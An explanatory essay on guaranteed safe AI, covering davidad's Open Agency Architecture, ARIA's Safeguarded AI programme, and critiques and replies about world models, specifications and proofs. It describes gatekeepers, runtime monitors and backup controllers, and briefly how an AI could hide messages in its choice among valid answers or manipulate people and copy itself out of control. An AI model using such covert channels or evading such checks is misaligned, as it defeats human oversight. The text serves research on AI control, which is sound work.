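# Could guaranteed safe AI work? Objections to davidad's Open Agency Architecture, and the replies

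## What the proposal promises and what it must assume

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody has good reason to trust. An AI may act only when a mathematical proof shows that its action stays within a written safety limit, given a mathematical description of the part of the world the action affects. The best-known proposal began as the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a plan by David Dalrymple ("davidad"). It grew into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research.

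AI companies have relied mostly on testing. They ask a model many questions, or have skilled users try to provoke it into bad behaviour, and fix the faults they find. But a clean result shows little about how the model will handle inputs nobody tried, and a clever adversary will look for those inputs. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want proofs that cover them too.

### A proof about a small program

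Formal verification means proving mathematically that a fully specified system has a stated property. In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described a small example in which he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the learned procedure as Python code, and the researchers proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The network had learned the method children learn at school, adding digits from right to left and carrying when necessary.

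A proof covers every pair of numbers, while testing a million pairs would leave infinitely many untried. Such a proof typically uses a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, the statement could be that after *k* digits, the number written so far plus 2^*k* times the carry equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last *k* digits of each input. Both sides are zero before the first digit, and processing another column keeps them equal whatever the digits are. They are therefore still equal when the digits run out, and the code then has the right answer.

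Checking such a proof is easy, even though finding it can take great effort. Tegmark and Omohundro note in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that a complete checker for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let an AI they distrust search for the proof, as long as they trust the checker.

A proof that a program adds correctly covers only its code, not a faulty chip or what somebody does with the sum. This hardly matters for addition, but nearly everything people fear from a powerful AI happens outside the code, in places like laboratories and power grids. A proof can cover what happens there only if someone first describes those places mathematically.

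### Three components and a gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and defined its three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally, it also issues a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that others can check easily.

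An appendix to the paper gives formal definitions. A world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Where people know the odds, one distribution is enough. Where nobody can confidently state a single probability, such as for what a particular person will do (this is called Knightian uncertainty), the set holds many distributions, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the AI has seen so far. The specification assigns each policy a number between 0 and 1 in each world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The number might be the worst-case probability that the policy injures someone, and the permitted range might be anything below one in a million.

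In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) uses the components as a *gatekeeper*, a checkpoint between a powerful AI and the world. One use he suggests is balancing an electricity grid, which would work roughly as follows. Engineers and AI assistants write a model of the grid, including its demand, generators and the ways its lines fail, and human experts audit it. People with a stake in the grid agree on a specification, such as a maximum chance of a blackout over the next hour. Developers then train one of the most capable AI models available into a controller whose form makes it easier to verify. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the resulting certificate. If it passes, the controller runs. If not, a more cautious backup controller stays in charge, and developers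 use any counterexample found for further training. During operation, a runtime monitor compares incoming measurements with what the model allows and switches to the backup if they don't match.

### How the plan changed

The OAA was meant to do much more than run a grid well. The goal in davidad's late 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, was an AI that could help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which some uncontrolled AI might cause a catastrophe. The plan rested on four hypotheses, which Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie restated more plainly in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in April 2023.

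*Scientific sufficiency* is the hypothesis that people can build a world model accurate enough that behaviour verified in the model will also hold in reality, and that humans can understand this model as they understand existing science. The model need not contain all of science. Kolly and Segerie expect it to start at quantum chemistry and work upwards, because an AI that passes the check would avoid risky physics experiments anyway. *Deontic sufficiency* is the hypothesis that people can write down a set of limits that would make catastrophe unlikely if the AI stayed within all of them. This is a smaller task than writing down human values. Davidad's example is that someone with no understanding of music can still protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

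*Model-checking feasibility* is the hypothesis that computers will be able to prove bounds on how well a trained policy keeps to those limits, and soon enough for the important developers to switch. AI may speed up the checking, but the correctness of the answer must not depend on it. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. They add that, for AIs that act in an environment, the methods still worked only in simple settings. The *time-bounded optimisation thesis* is that developers can train an AI to finish its job and stop, for example with a reward that turns negative after a deadline.

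According to davidad, if any hypothesis failed, the failure would show before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing when the failure is a missing proof, because nothing runs without a certificate. It is less convincing for scientific sufficiency, because a model that omits some route to harm can still yield a valid certificate that doesn't reveal the omission.

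Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, approached the problem from computer security. They proposed that powerful chips should run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety, and that DNA synthesisers and drones should also require such a proof to operate. They expected these programs to be mostly ordinary verified code, which neural networks would help discover. In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* brought the two lines of work together. Its 17 authors include davidad, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

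ARIA published the first version of its thesis that February, and in March davidad marked the OAA draft as largely outdated by it. Safe transformative AI remained the distant aim, but ARIA committed to delivering a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as grids, supply chains or clinical trials. So an objection that defeats the OAA, with its model of everything from chemistry to civilisation, may not defeat the later, smaller plan. ARIA changed the programme's course in November 2025.

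### What "guarantee" means

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee as a quantitative assurance that a system meets its specification *with respect to a world model*. Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the paper and wrote the main reply to its critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives examples of guarantees of different strengths. A plain proof might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time. A sound bound might establish that, if the model holds, a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. The weakest kind is an estimate that would settle on a correct bound if the computation ran forever. Ammann acknowledges that such an estimate can be wrong at any given moment because the computation may have missed a way the system could fail.

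All of these depend on the model, and the paper includes a small calculation of how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy meets its specification over *n* steps of the model. Then the policy meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof gives certainty only within the model, so ε has to come from experiment or judgement.

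The guarantee is about a model of the world, so runtime monitoring is useful for detecting when the model stops fitting. A commenter on Ammann's reply objected that monitoring would be pointless to anyone who believed they had a guarantee, which would be fair if the guarantee were about the world itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked.

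| Component | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions buried in the training data; 1: a black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against models that scientists wrote; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
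| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges; 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that leaves some concepts to neural networks; 5: AI-written rules whose parts humans have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative result; 1–2: tests | 3–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: estimates that become correct only in the limit | 8: estimates with a known error after finite time; 9: a sound bound; 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

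According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. In its thesis, ARIA aimed for levels 7 to 9, after a revision that allowed estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided they incorporated adversarial training. So the government programme was willing to accept level 7, which is below what its own director's paper requires for strong guarantees.

### Zero failures or bounded risk

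Ammann singles out two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (October 2024). Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. He told his audience that he likes formal verification but had seen many papers that over-claim.

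Dickson charges that the advocates promise a failure rate of zero. He writes that rough estimates of failure rates would be reasonable, but that most advocates believe they can get proofs that effectively rule out failure for complex AI systems operating in the physical world. As evidence, he mainly quotes Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible", and that anyone who wants an AI never to lie, escape or invent bioweapons must never run a version that does not provably obey. Agustín Martínez Suñe, replying to the essay, called this description inaccurate. He pointed out that the 2024 paper allows the specification itself to contain probabilities of harm, and the verifier to compute a bound on failure with a known rate of convergence.

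Dickson and Martínez Suñe are each right about different texts. Dickson reads Tegmark and Omohundro correctly. Their paper mentions bounds on probability only in its closing list of unsolved problems. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and that a capable enough adversary may well find it. On that view, an adversary could exploit even a small remaining probability of failure. In his talk, Tegmark wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", but the law he proposes would accept "quantitative safety bounds at least". The 2024 paper and Dalrymple's thesis plainly support Martínez Suñe. The paper includes bounded risk in its definition, and the thesis gives an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences as its example of what a gatekeeper should prove.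 Omohundro later described provably safe AI, with Ben Goldhaber in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), as one strategy within the broader guaranteed safe AI family. Dickson's charge is therefore wrong as a description of that family.

Dickson's better reply is that, for the most important dangers, only a probability very close to zero is worth having. If a DNA synthesiser lets a dangerous sequence through 1% of the time, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of success. This seems correct, so advocates gain less than it first appears by promising "rarely" instead of "never". They still gain something, because one in a billion is a bound, and other safety-critical industries already work with bounds of this sort. Dickson adds that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would probably need nearly as detailed a model as one close to 100%. That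 is harder to accept as a general rule, because a crude model can support a strong guarantee if its assumptions are conservative enough.

### The argument in five premises

On either reading, the proposal depends on much the same assumptions. In his thesis, Dalrymple set out to refute three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that AI which provably meets such a specification could not compete, and that nobody would use it even if it could. The OAA's hypotheses add assumptions about the world model and the search for a proof. Neither list addresses a question that Dickson presses, which is whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Combining all of these gives the following argument that guaranteed safe AI can work for a particular use, such as running a power grid or screening DNA orders.

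1. People, with help from AI, can write a world model that takes in everything relevant to safety that might happen, without making it so loose that nothing useful follows.
2. They can write a specification such that meeting it is enough to avoid the harm in question.
3. Someone, most likely an AI, can find a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, with a low enough bound on the probability of failure.
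4. The proof applies to the system that actually runs, on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes.
5. All of this arrives before AI without such proofs has done the damage, and at a price that developers and their customers will pay.

Guaranteed safe AI can work for a given use if all five premises hold for it. Hatfield-Dodds disputes the first, third and fifth, arguing that the world is partly unknown, that a neural network contains far too many numbers to reason about, and that hand-checkable software will perform worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Dickson disputes all but the third, granting that better AI is likely to help find proofs. He focuses most on the first, with the modelling of human biology as his main example. Ammann thinks the premises are likely enough to be true to deserve serious investment, but only for some uses. She gives up on safe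 chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it, and puts her hopes in systems like grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate.

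## Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Dickson thinks the proposal fails at its first premise, the world model. A proof applies to symbols and rules, so a proof about a physical danger requires describing that danger in symbols first. The dangers people fear most involve human bodies and minds, which he thinks are far too complicated to describe this way. Even a perfect description would need data about the starting state, and for most of these dangers nobody can collect it.

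### The case against

Dickson illustrates the gap between symbols and the world with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check the design of the lander's computer system in every state it could reach. The check did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming errors account for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect code would still leave most of it.

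As an example of complexity, he argues that to know whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal cell", a bacterium stripped down to few more genes than it needs to live. That cell has about two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He thinks misinformation would be even harder to model, because someone modelling the effects of a chatbot's answer could not know whose mind to model.

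As for the starting data, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes. One of the scientists said a whole-brain map was unlikely in the next few decades.

Cell models have improved since Dickson wrote. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses a whole-cell model to simulate a full cell cycle, which takes about 105 minutes on average across 50 simulations. That is five times as long as the 2022 simulation, but the organism is still the minimal cell. More detailed models require other compromises. The model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* contains 7,193 proteins, but its builders gave it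 half the diameter of a typical real cell, and so about an eighth of the volume, to keep the computation manageable. Greenwood (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*, that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, is still awarding annual prizes for progress towards a virtual cell.

*Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* gives an example of how a detailed model can mislead. In two recent models of JCVI-Syn3A cells, the DNA spread through the whole cell, as it does in reality. But the modellers had left out most of the proteins and all the electrical forces, and had fitted the DNA into whatever space remained, so it was almost bound to spread. A valid proof about where the DNA goes in those models would therefore reveal very little about the real cell.

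Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection. He says that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That seems right, and moving the problem into a world model is worthwhile if it becomes easier to inspect there. They give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because a safety proof needs a model that includes every route to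 harm, while an attacker needs to understand only one and can find it partly by trial and error.

### Sound rather than exact

Ammann's main answer, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that safety rarely requires exact prediction. Suppose a model predicts only that a machine's temperature is below 50 degrees. That prediction is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. If the machine is dangerous only above 60, the prediction is precise enough to show that it is safe.

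A model is a *sound overapproximation* if it includes everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. In the simplest case, without probabilities, each real state *x* has a counterpart *a*(*x*) in the model. The model is sound if, whenever *x* can turn into *x′*, *a*(*x*) can turn into *a*(*x′*). Every real sequence of states then has a matching sequence in the model. If the model also labels the counterpart of every dangerous state as dangerous, and no sequence in the model reaches a state with that label, then no real sequence reaches a dangerous state.

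This also weakens the objection about starting data. Omohundro's example of reasoning without simulation is a weight on an ideal spring, which obeys *mx″* = −*kx*. Predicting exactly where the weight will be at noon tomorrow requires its exact position and velocity now. But its energy, ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², never changes, so if the energy is at most *E*, the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from the centre. The only starting data needed for this bound is an upper limit on the energy. One of Dickson's readers doubted that minds allow such shortcuts. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems will probably stay hard to predict in detail, but said that people could still keep it within limits.

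A model also does not need to describe every level of detail. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the researchers found that approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This simplification is useful but not yet sound because, as Ammann acknowledges, its error has no certified limit.

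To show that a simplification is sound, someone must either derive it from something better established or test it. Omohundro favours derivation because physicists have laws that cover everything in ordinary life. Critics reply that nobody can calculate how water freezes from those laws alone, let alone how a cell behaves, and that engineers mostly rely on measurements. These claims are compatible. But measurements can miss a rare case, so a model based on them is only probably sound.

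A sound model also has to combine known odds with Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can state the odds. Dalrymple and colleagues treat human behaviour as Knightian, because a model of people that was both accurate and understandable would be an achievement on the scale of general AI.

Suppose that a power line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in the next hour. If it fails, the chance of a blackout is 1 in 100 if the operator follows the emergency procedure and 1 in 10 if the operator ignores it. Nobody can say how likely the operator is to follow the procedure, so the verifier assumes the worst and multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/10, which gives a chance of a blackout of at most 1 in 10,000. But if the set of possible operators also includes one who deliberately cuts the power, the upper bound rises to 1, which is correct but useless.

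### How a true bound becomes useless

A bound is called *vacuous* if it is true but too loose to rule out anything of interest. A verifier can easily end up with one even without saboteurs. The simplest way to calculate with unknown quantities is interval arithmetic, which uses ranges instead of single numbers. It subtracts [*c*, *d*] from [*a*, *b*] by taking the worst case at each end, which gives [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*].

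If *x* is any number between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0, but the rule gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two *x*'s as unrelated numbers. Omohundro himself uses this example to explain why simple methods overestimate so badly.

The looseness grows when a calculation has many steps. In units where the spring's *m* and *k* are both 1, its position an eighth of a cycle later is (*x* + *v*)/√2 and its velocity is (*v* − *x*)/√2. If both start between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts both between −√2 and √2 after one step, and each further step widens the range by the same factor. After 20 steps, or two and a half cycles, the computed range for the position is −1,024 to 1,024. But the energy argument shows that the weight never goes beyond 1.42. If the spring breaks at 2, then after three steps interval arithmetic can no longer rule out a break.

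Better methods exist, but they take more computation. A verifier can cut the range into pieces and treat each one separately. With *n* equal pieces, the bound on *x* − *x* shrinks to [−1/*n*, 1/*n*], so a thousand pieces bring it within a thousandth of the truth. This takes little computation for one variable, but ten variables, each cut into a thousand pieces, give 10^30 combinations. A verifier can avoid much of this work by discarding regions once it has shown they are safe, or by tracking how the variables depend on each other. In an exchange with Omohundro, one critic pointed out that tracking every possible dependence takes exponential time, and predicted that simple interval methods would give vacuous bounds for a large language model.

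Omohundro accepts that bounding such networks may not be fruitful. He would have the AI produce a simpler controller and a proof about it instead. He also expects AI theorem provers to find much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic does. A simpler controller helps, but the grid or the cell it acts on remains just as complicated.

Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that sound models with non-vacuous bounds are feasible. This is too strong as a general claim, because the spring has such a model. But the spring is an easy case, because physicists know to track its energy. Engineers may find a quantity that plays the same role for a power grid, but nobody knows what it would be for a human body.

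### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The most concrete disagreement is over DNA synthesisers, machines that make genetic material to order. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that no such machine should operate without a proof of safety. Dickson took this to require a proof that the DNA could not harm anyone, so he asks for a simulated body. Hatfield-Dodds read the proposal the same way and told his audience, "This is like a thousand years of progress in microbiology being asked for."

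Ammann argues that to guarantee that a virus will not infect people, it is enough to show that it can't enter their cells. This doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough, which would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. A model would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. For each pair, it would need to simulate only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

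This is a good example of overapproximation, because it treats every virus that might get in as dangerous, whatever it would do next. Ammann concedes that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies and raise an alarm over many useful drugs. She proposes preparing antibodies against each suspect fragment in advance and refusing synthesis only where that proves impossible, but she says this is too hard for now.

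The test would also miss DNA that does harm without any virus entering a human cell, for instance by coding for a toxin or causing disease in crops. Dickson mentions sequences inserted into human cells by gene editing. And because the test checks proteins two at a time, it is sound only if larger combinations make no difference. Ammann has shown that Dickson is wrong to think that only a whole-body simulation would do, but she has replaced his question with a smaller one, and even that depends on protein models whose errors can be bounded.

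Omohundro's answer takes almost all the biology out of the proof. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he explained that he and Tegmark had assumed a whitelist of DNA sequences approved by a body such as a biosafety board, and had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. The proof then has to show only that no AI can make the machine produce a sequence that isn't on the list. Looking up a sequence on a list is an ordinary computation, so the remaining difficulty lies in the physical machine.

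The whitelist is by far the most practical of the three ideas, but it guarantees only that the machine obeys the board. The board can still make a mistake, and researchers who need a new sequence have to wait for its approval. The proponents also ask for more than a whitelist. The 2023 paper says that AI systems for biochemical design should withhold designs unless they are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, describe a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson was responding to that example, and a whitelist doesn't provide that verification.

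### Monitors and a trusted backup

Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, if they can be had at all. Ammann replies that short periods may be enough, and describes a design called *black-box simplex*. It has two controllers. The advanced one performs well, but nobody needs to understand it. The baseline one is cautious, and engineers trust it. A state is *recoverable* if the baseline controller can bring the system to safety from there. The design then works as follows:

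1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. The advanced controller proposes an action.
3. A checker uses the world model to work out every state that the action might lead to.
4. If all of them are recoverable, the action goes ahead, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. If any is not, the baseline controller takes over while it still can.

Each check covers only the next step or two, but if the model is sound, the checks together keep the system recoverable for as long as it runs.

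For example, a car might be travelling at 30 metres per second, 100 metres from a stationary lorry. Its baseline controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The advanced controller proposes to speed up slightly for half a second. The car would then be travelling at 31 metres per second, with 84.75 metres left and a stopping distance of about 80 metres, so the checker allows it. The advanced controller next proposes to hold that speed for another half-second. That would leave 69.25 metres, less than the stopping distance, so the checker rejects it. The baseline controller brakes instead, and the car stops almost 5 metres from the lorry.

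The checker relied on the figure for the brakes, though it didn't have to predict how the advanced controller would drive. On a wet road that halves the brakes' effect, the car would need about 160 metres to stop, and the backup could not stop it in time. The runtime monitor is there to detect weak braking, but it has to do so earlier in the journey, while the car can still slow down, because detecting it during the emergency stop is too late.

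A monitor helps only if reality departs from the model early enough for the system to respond, and in a way that the sensors can detect. The system also needs a way to reach a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so a backup has to be able to bring the car to a safe state. A DNA synthesiser is easy to stop, but if the model has wrongly passed a dangerous sequence, the machine may behave exactly as expected, and the error may go undetected until someone falls ill.

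Hatfield-Dodds objected that a true guarantee would need no monitor, although he thinks monitoring is an excellent idea. His objection applies to anyone who presents the proof as the whole case for safety, but not to a guarantee relative to a model. Once a system needs a monitor, its safety also depends on how often the model fails and how often the monitor detects the failure in time, and people have to estimate both from experience.

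### What driverless cars show

Dickson uses driverless cars to judge how far such methods have come. Companies have invested heavily in these cars and lives are at stake, yet none comes with a proof that it will not crash. Engineers can't say in advance how many other people and vehicles a car will meet, let alone what they will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for such a proof either. In their design, engineers list the scenarios in which the car may operate and model the road, the weather and other road users in each. The car must follow a ranked set of rules within those scenarios. Outside them, a backup system must meet only a smaller core of safety rules, based on weaker assumptions. Monitors check whether the car is about to leave the conditions the model covers.

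Aviation already has something similar. Researchers formally verified part of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, assuming that aircraft follow its instructions and nothing breaks. They used simulations to study many of the problems they found. This proof about moving objects counts against the broadest version of Dickson's claim, but it works because the model includes so little.

The evidence for driverless cars, by contrast, is statistical. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a simple version of this kind of evidence. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. The estimate could stop applying if, for example, people began to drive more aggressively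 around such cars. A car can also have a low average failure rate and still have a particular weakness.

Statistics may well be enough for cars, because crashes happen often enough to count and each does limited harm. Nobody can measure a failure rate for engineered pandemics this way. This is the advocates' best reason for wanting a proof, but the proof would have to cover living systems, which scientists are furthest from being able to model.

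## Whether safety can be specified and the proof applied to a real machine

Even with a sound model of a power grid or a laboratory, an AI can get a valid certificate and still cause a kind of harm that the people who wrote the safety specification forgot to include.

### Harms that are hard to write down

Dickson gives the example of misinformation, and doubts that anyone can easily define the term. A specification could forbid false statements, but true sentences can also mislead people, and a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead them as effectively as a fake one. Whether a photograph misleads depends on its caption and on what the viewer already believes, so it can't be determined by testing the photograph alone.

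In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Hatfield-Dodds asked advocates what a world model and specification for a biology lab could look like if they had to "block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research". Esvelt is an MIT biologist who works on defences against engineered pandemics. Such research can need the same equipment and much of the same knowledge as an attack, so a list of forbidden procedures would tend to stop both or neither. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people around the machine.

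Human psychology is even harder to specify. Ammann says guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be able to model and exploit the people who talk to them. One commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that rules this out. Ammann's essay doesn't include one, but it does propose limiting how much the AI can communicate.

If an engineer asks for a maintenance schedule and 1,024 schedules meet the specification, the AI can pass on 10 bits of hidden information through its choice, because 2^10 is 1,024. Over 800 such requests, it could send a 1,000-character message. Ammann would therefore require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where that is too strict, she would limit the amount of information in the AI's choice.

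This is a good defence for problems with a single right answer. Engineers can often make the answer unique by adding a tie-breaking rule, although the AI then has to prove that every other schedule is worse. The defence doesn't help with conversation, where there is rarely only one correct reply.

### Limits instead of values

Ammann's main reply, like davidad's, is that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can list the states that the system must never enter, while a separate statement describes the job to be done. Engineers call the combination a *reach-avoid problem*. Every sequence of states that the model allows must reach *G*, the set of target states, without passing through *B*, the set of forbidden ones. For a grid, *B* might contain every state in which a line carries more than its rated load, and *G* every state in which all customers have power.

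This partly meets the biology challenge. A specification could forbid any state in which a live pathogen is outside the sealed rooms, and defensive research could continue inside them. But such a specification would not stop someone emailing a dangerous DNA sequence to a person with their own lab. Misinformation has no physical boundary to guard, because the harm lies in what people come to believe.

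Ammann also points to black-box simplex, the design with a trusted backup controller. It makes the proof easier but helps less with the specification, since someone still has to define which states count as safe.

A capable AI may also look for whatever the specification leaves out. Omohundro suggests writing the design rules for bridges in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that anyone could check that a new design follows them. A commenter replied that these rules work because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit the gaps. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attackers, so somebody has to describe that class without leaving gaps.

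Another commenter described a version of this problem in software. A programmer can prove that her program does what she intends. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, she would have to describe everything that might go wrong in every system her program might contact. Omohundro's approach of protecting the target suggests an answer. If the server's owner proves that no input can break it, nobody needs to prove that the programs contacting it won't break it. This seems right for servers, but nobody can rebuild a human body or mind to a verified design.

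### Who checks the specification

Ammann hopes that narrow AI systems will help find gaps in a draft specification by searching it for surprising consequences and counterexamples, which people could then use to revise it. She adds that a written specification can be audited. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, where it isn't entirely clear how the principles affect what the model does. Being able to read the specification is an advantage, but auditors also have to notice what is missing from it.

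*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses how to turn what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. Even a simple request can be ambiguous. If a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the right answer might be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. Only the user knows which answer they want, so there is no independent authority on whether a specification is correct.

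In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. A program that always returned an empty list would have met both requirements.

An automated check found the mistake. It starts from an input and its correct output, alters the output, and counts how many altered versions the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. The reviewers' specification rejects "2, 5" and "2, 2" but accepts "2" and the empty list. The corrected specification, which requires the result to contain an element *if and only if* both lists contain it, rejects all four. Across the evaluation, the checks found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled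 and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network formats into specifications, and a compiler then used these to produce provably correct code for reading the formats. But most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained functions. Software with side effects or many simultaneous processes is still an open problem.

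These methods would also work for some uses of guaranteed safe AI. The empty-list problem arises for a power grid too, because a controller that switches everything off will never overload a line, which is why Ammann's separate statement of the job matters. Engineers could also check whether a draft specification forbids every blackout on record. No such records exist for an engineered pandemic, so the test would cover only disasters that somebody had imagined.

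ARIA has come to treat this as a central problem. In May 2026, it replaced Dalrymple's thesis with one by Ammann, who was by then the programme's director. She lists Lahiri's paper as further reading and writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. She also treats choosing an acceptable risk as partly political. A grid's customers and its owners may want different limits on the chance of a blackout, and a proof can't show which limit to choose.

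### Closed domains and open dangers

Ammann concedes that some domains are out of reach, including safe chatbots. She also says that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their behaviour predictable in bulk. If each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, the number that do will almost always be within 1,500 of 100,000, so the total can be predicted without modelling any single household. But if half-time in a televised football match prompts many of them to boil a kettle at once, the households are no longer independent and the calculation fails.

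Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates are inconsistent about what the approach covers. They defend its feasibility by limiting it to "well-understood closed domains", which exclude natural language, but argue that it is important because "we need rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI". He acknowledged that the two claims often come from different people.

The complaint fairly describes Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper. They wrote that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a survey ranging from bioterrorism to rogue AI, and their examples include armies of persuasive bots.

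Ammann is more careful, and says that guaranteed safe AI won't solve every problem. She does argue that it's important because AIs might manipulate people or copy themselves out of a company's control, and that it's feasible because it could work for grids and supply chains. But she connects the two by arguing that verified infrastructure would be harder for any AI to attack, including an unverified one, so a proof about a closed system can protect against an open-ended danger. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection for attacks on infrastructure, but not for persuasion or for the general-purpose assistants that companies already sell.

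### From the proof to the machine

Even a perfect specification applies first to a mathematical object. By Dickson's figures, 50 of every 100 Mars missions fail, and perfect software would save about 10 of those, provided that nothing else then went wrong with them. Saving ten missions would easily justify the effort of a proof, but it would not guarantee success, because the other 40 would still fail.

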